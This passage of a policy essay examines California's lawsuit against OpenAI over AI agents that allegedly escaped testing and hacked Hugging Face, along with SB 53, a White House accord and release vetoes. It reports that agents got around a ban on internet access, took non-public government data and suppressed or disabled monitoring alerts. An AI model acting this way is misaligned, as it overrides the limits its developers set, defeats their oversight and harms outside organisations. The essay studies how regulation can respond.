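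The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, OpenAI then used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after deliberately removing the safeguards it uses in its products, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

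That allegation is about adherence, but it is broader than a claim that OpenAI broke its published framework. The introduction to the complaint doesn't name the policies, so they could include OpenAI's internal ban on internet access, which the agents got around in July. A court can consider rules like this that outsiders had never seen, while a comparison between the framework and OpenAI's public conduct would miss them.

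California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state's complaint says one agent obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

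OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI's actions since July included stronger safeguards and detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled. The company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

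The argument about other companies is relevant to fairness, but it is a poor defence. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have. If unsafe testing is unlawful, that would be a reason to sue them too. The argument could matter more to foreseeability, but there it may hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every developer knows about is easier to foresee.

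No court has tested the allegations. On 22 November the Attorney General repeated his accusations in a newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No ruling or filing in the case seems to have appeared since.

### What the lawsuit could change

California wants the court to stop the alleged conduct, make OpenAI give up profits from it and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If it is each loss of control, then 80 incidents and two defendants come to $400,000. If it is each customer whom OpenAI misled, a million customers would come to $5 billion. (The million is invented.)

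Court orders could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no mandate to examine why the safeguards failed, but evidence from a court case could show why, unless the two sides settle first.

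The unfair-competition claim also offers a way to enforce promises that no AI law covers. The argument is that a company misleads people in the course of its business if it tells the public that it takes certain precautions but does not take them, and people rely on that statement when they decide whether to use the product or accept the risk. On this view, a safety framework is like any other claim about a product, and a regulator can enforce it without special powers over AI.

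The argument is strongest for definite statements about the present, such as "we monitor every test", and weaker for plans, because a company can sincerely intend to do something and later change its mind. Customers learn so little from a framework full of "may" and "appropriate" that it can hardly mislead them. Consumer protection law therefore gives companies the same incentive to promise less as SB 53 does.

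OpenAI could lose on the nuisance claim even if it had never promised anything. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. A company facing both claims has little to gain from a vaguer framework, which would protect it against only one of them. But courts would have to decide how dangerous a test must be to count as a nuisance, and they have no record of past AI accidents to draw on.

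The lawsuit may also lead other companies to publish less about their failures, because the complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI disclosed, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California could answer that OpenAI disclosed too little, since the figure of 80 incidents was higher than anything it had told the public. A law that requires detailed incident reports would reduce the incentive to publish less, because staying silent would no longer be the safer choice.

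SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires developers to report only some safety incidents. A loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident of the year. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore plausibly argue that the law did not require it to report the attack.

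Myrow reports that fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had already issued a subpoena in August.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary, and he called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

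Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for an external auditor, and it covers some of the same companies more than a year before the first Illinois audits. A large developer that fails to get an audit can be fined under the Illinois law, while a company that never appoints an auditor under the accord breaks its promise to the president without violating a statute.

Consumer-protection law could give the accord some legal force. If a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, but the auditor saw only a slide presentation, a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. They would have much weaker grounds for a case if the company stopped talking about the accord. Enforcement also depends on whether officials are willing to sue. California has shown that it is, but federal officials may hesitate to sue over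 an agreement that the White House arranged.

The accord does not displace the state laws. Congress could do so, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Illinois allows this for incident reports, risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so a voluntary accord without detailed requirements would be unlikely to qualify.

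### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check what the companies say. As evidence accumulates, lawmakers can write more specific rules with less risk that those rules won't work.

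The Legislature had good reason to leave safety standards out of SB 53, despite complaints about their absence. Setting them in 2025 would have meant choosing thresholds for tests that experts still disagree about, and some of those tests became useless within a year. New York and Illinois have also adopted similar laws.

It is more convincing on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives the state documents that companies write about themselves, but no right to inspect a model or audit a company. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but according to his own complaint, they produced little in OpenAI's case. If that is accurate, California had to go to court to get information that a verification system should have provided routinely.

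Ziosi acknowledges that California needs a stronger network of evaluators and better information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The hardest problem may be recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next, because a quarterly summary could arrive after the models it describes have been replaced several times.

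By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised reports on the incidents companies disclose. The first report should give some idea of how much evidence the law is producing. If it lists almost no incidents after a year like 2026, the definition of an incident is probably too narrow.

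Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in its conclusions. One member of the writing group went to Anthropic, another went to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser went to OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves.

### Whether an evaluator should be able to block a release

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release in advance. A large developer can publish its transparency report on the day it launches a model, so the state may have no time to react before the release. EU regulators can order a recall only after release. Ziosi expects many governments to want assurance that a model has passed appropriate tests before they allow companies to deploy it. Proposals for a government evaluator differ mainly in what happens if a model fails its evaluation.

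An evaluator without a veto can test the model, warn the company and perhaps publish the results, but the company decides whether to release it. This works if the company is cautious or fears bad publicity, and the government doesn't have to defend every approval. But if a launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a warning or a $1 million fine will not stop a company determined to go ahead.

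An evaluator with a veto can stop the release of a dangerous model, but it will also block some safe ones. If 1 in 100 new models is dangerous, 1,000 models would include 10 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones. An evaluator that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones would block 8 of the dangerous models and about 50 of the safe ones, so about 86% of its vetoes would be mistakes.

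The vetoes still do more good than harm if preventing one dangerous release is worth more than about six unnecessary delays. It plainly is for a model that could cause thousands of deaths, but it may not be for one that might cause a data breach. This is an argument for limiting the veto to the most severe risks, where even frequent unnecessary delays do less harm than one dangerous release.

The effect of a legal duty also depends on who has the burden of proof. If an evaluator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the company can benefit from poor tests, because a weak result leaves it free to launch the model. Requiring the company to prove that the model is safe gives it a reason to develop better tests. But no test can show that an ability is absent, so an evaluator who demanded certainty would never approve anything. Under a workable rule, the company would have to present a safety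 case that meets a stated standard, and someone in government would need enough expertise to judge it.

A veto over releases also doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To cover these, the government would need the power to stop training or internal use. That power is far more intrusive, because officials would have to follow the company's work as it happened. SB 53 takes a small step towards such monitoring by requiring quarterly summaries of internal risks, but companies write these themselves, after the fact.
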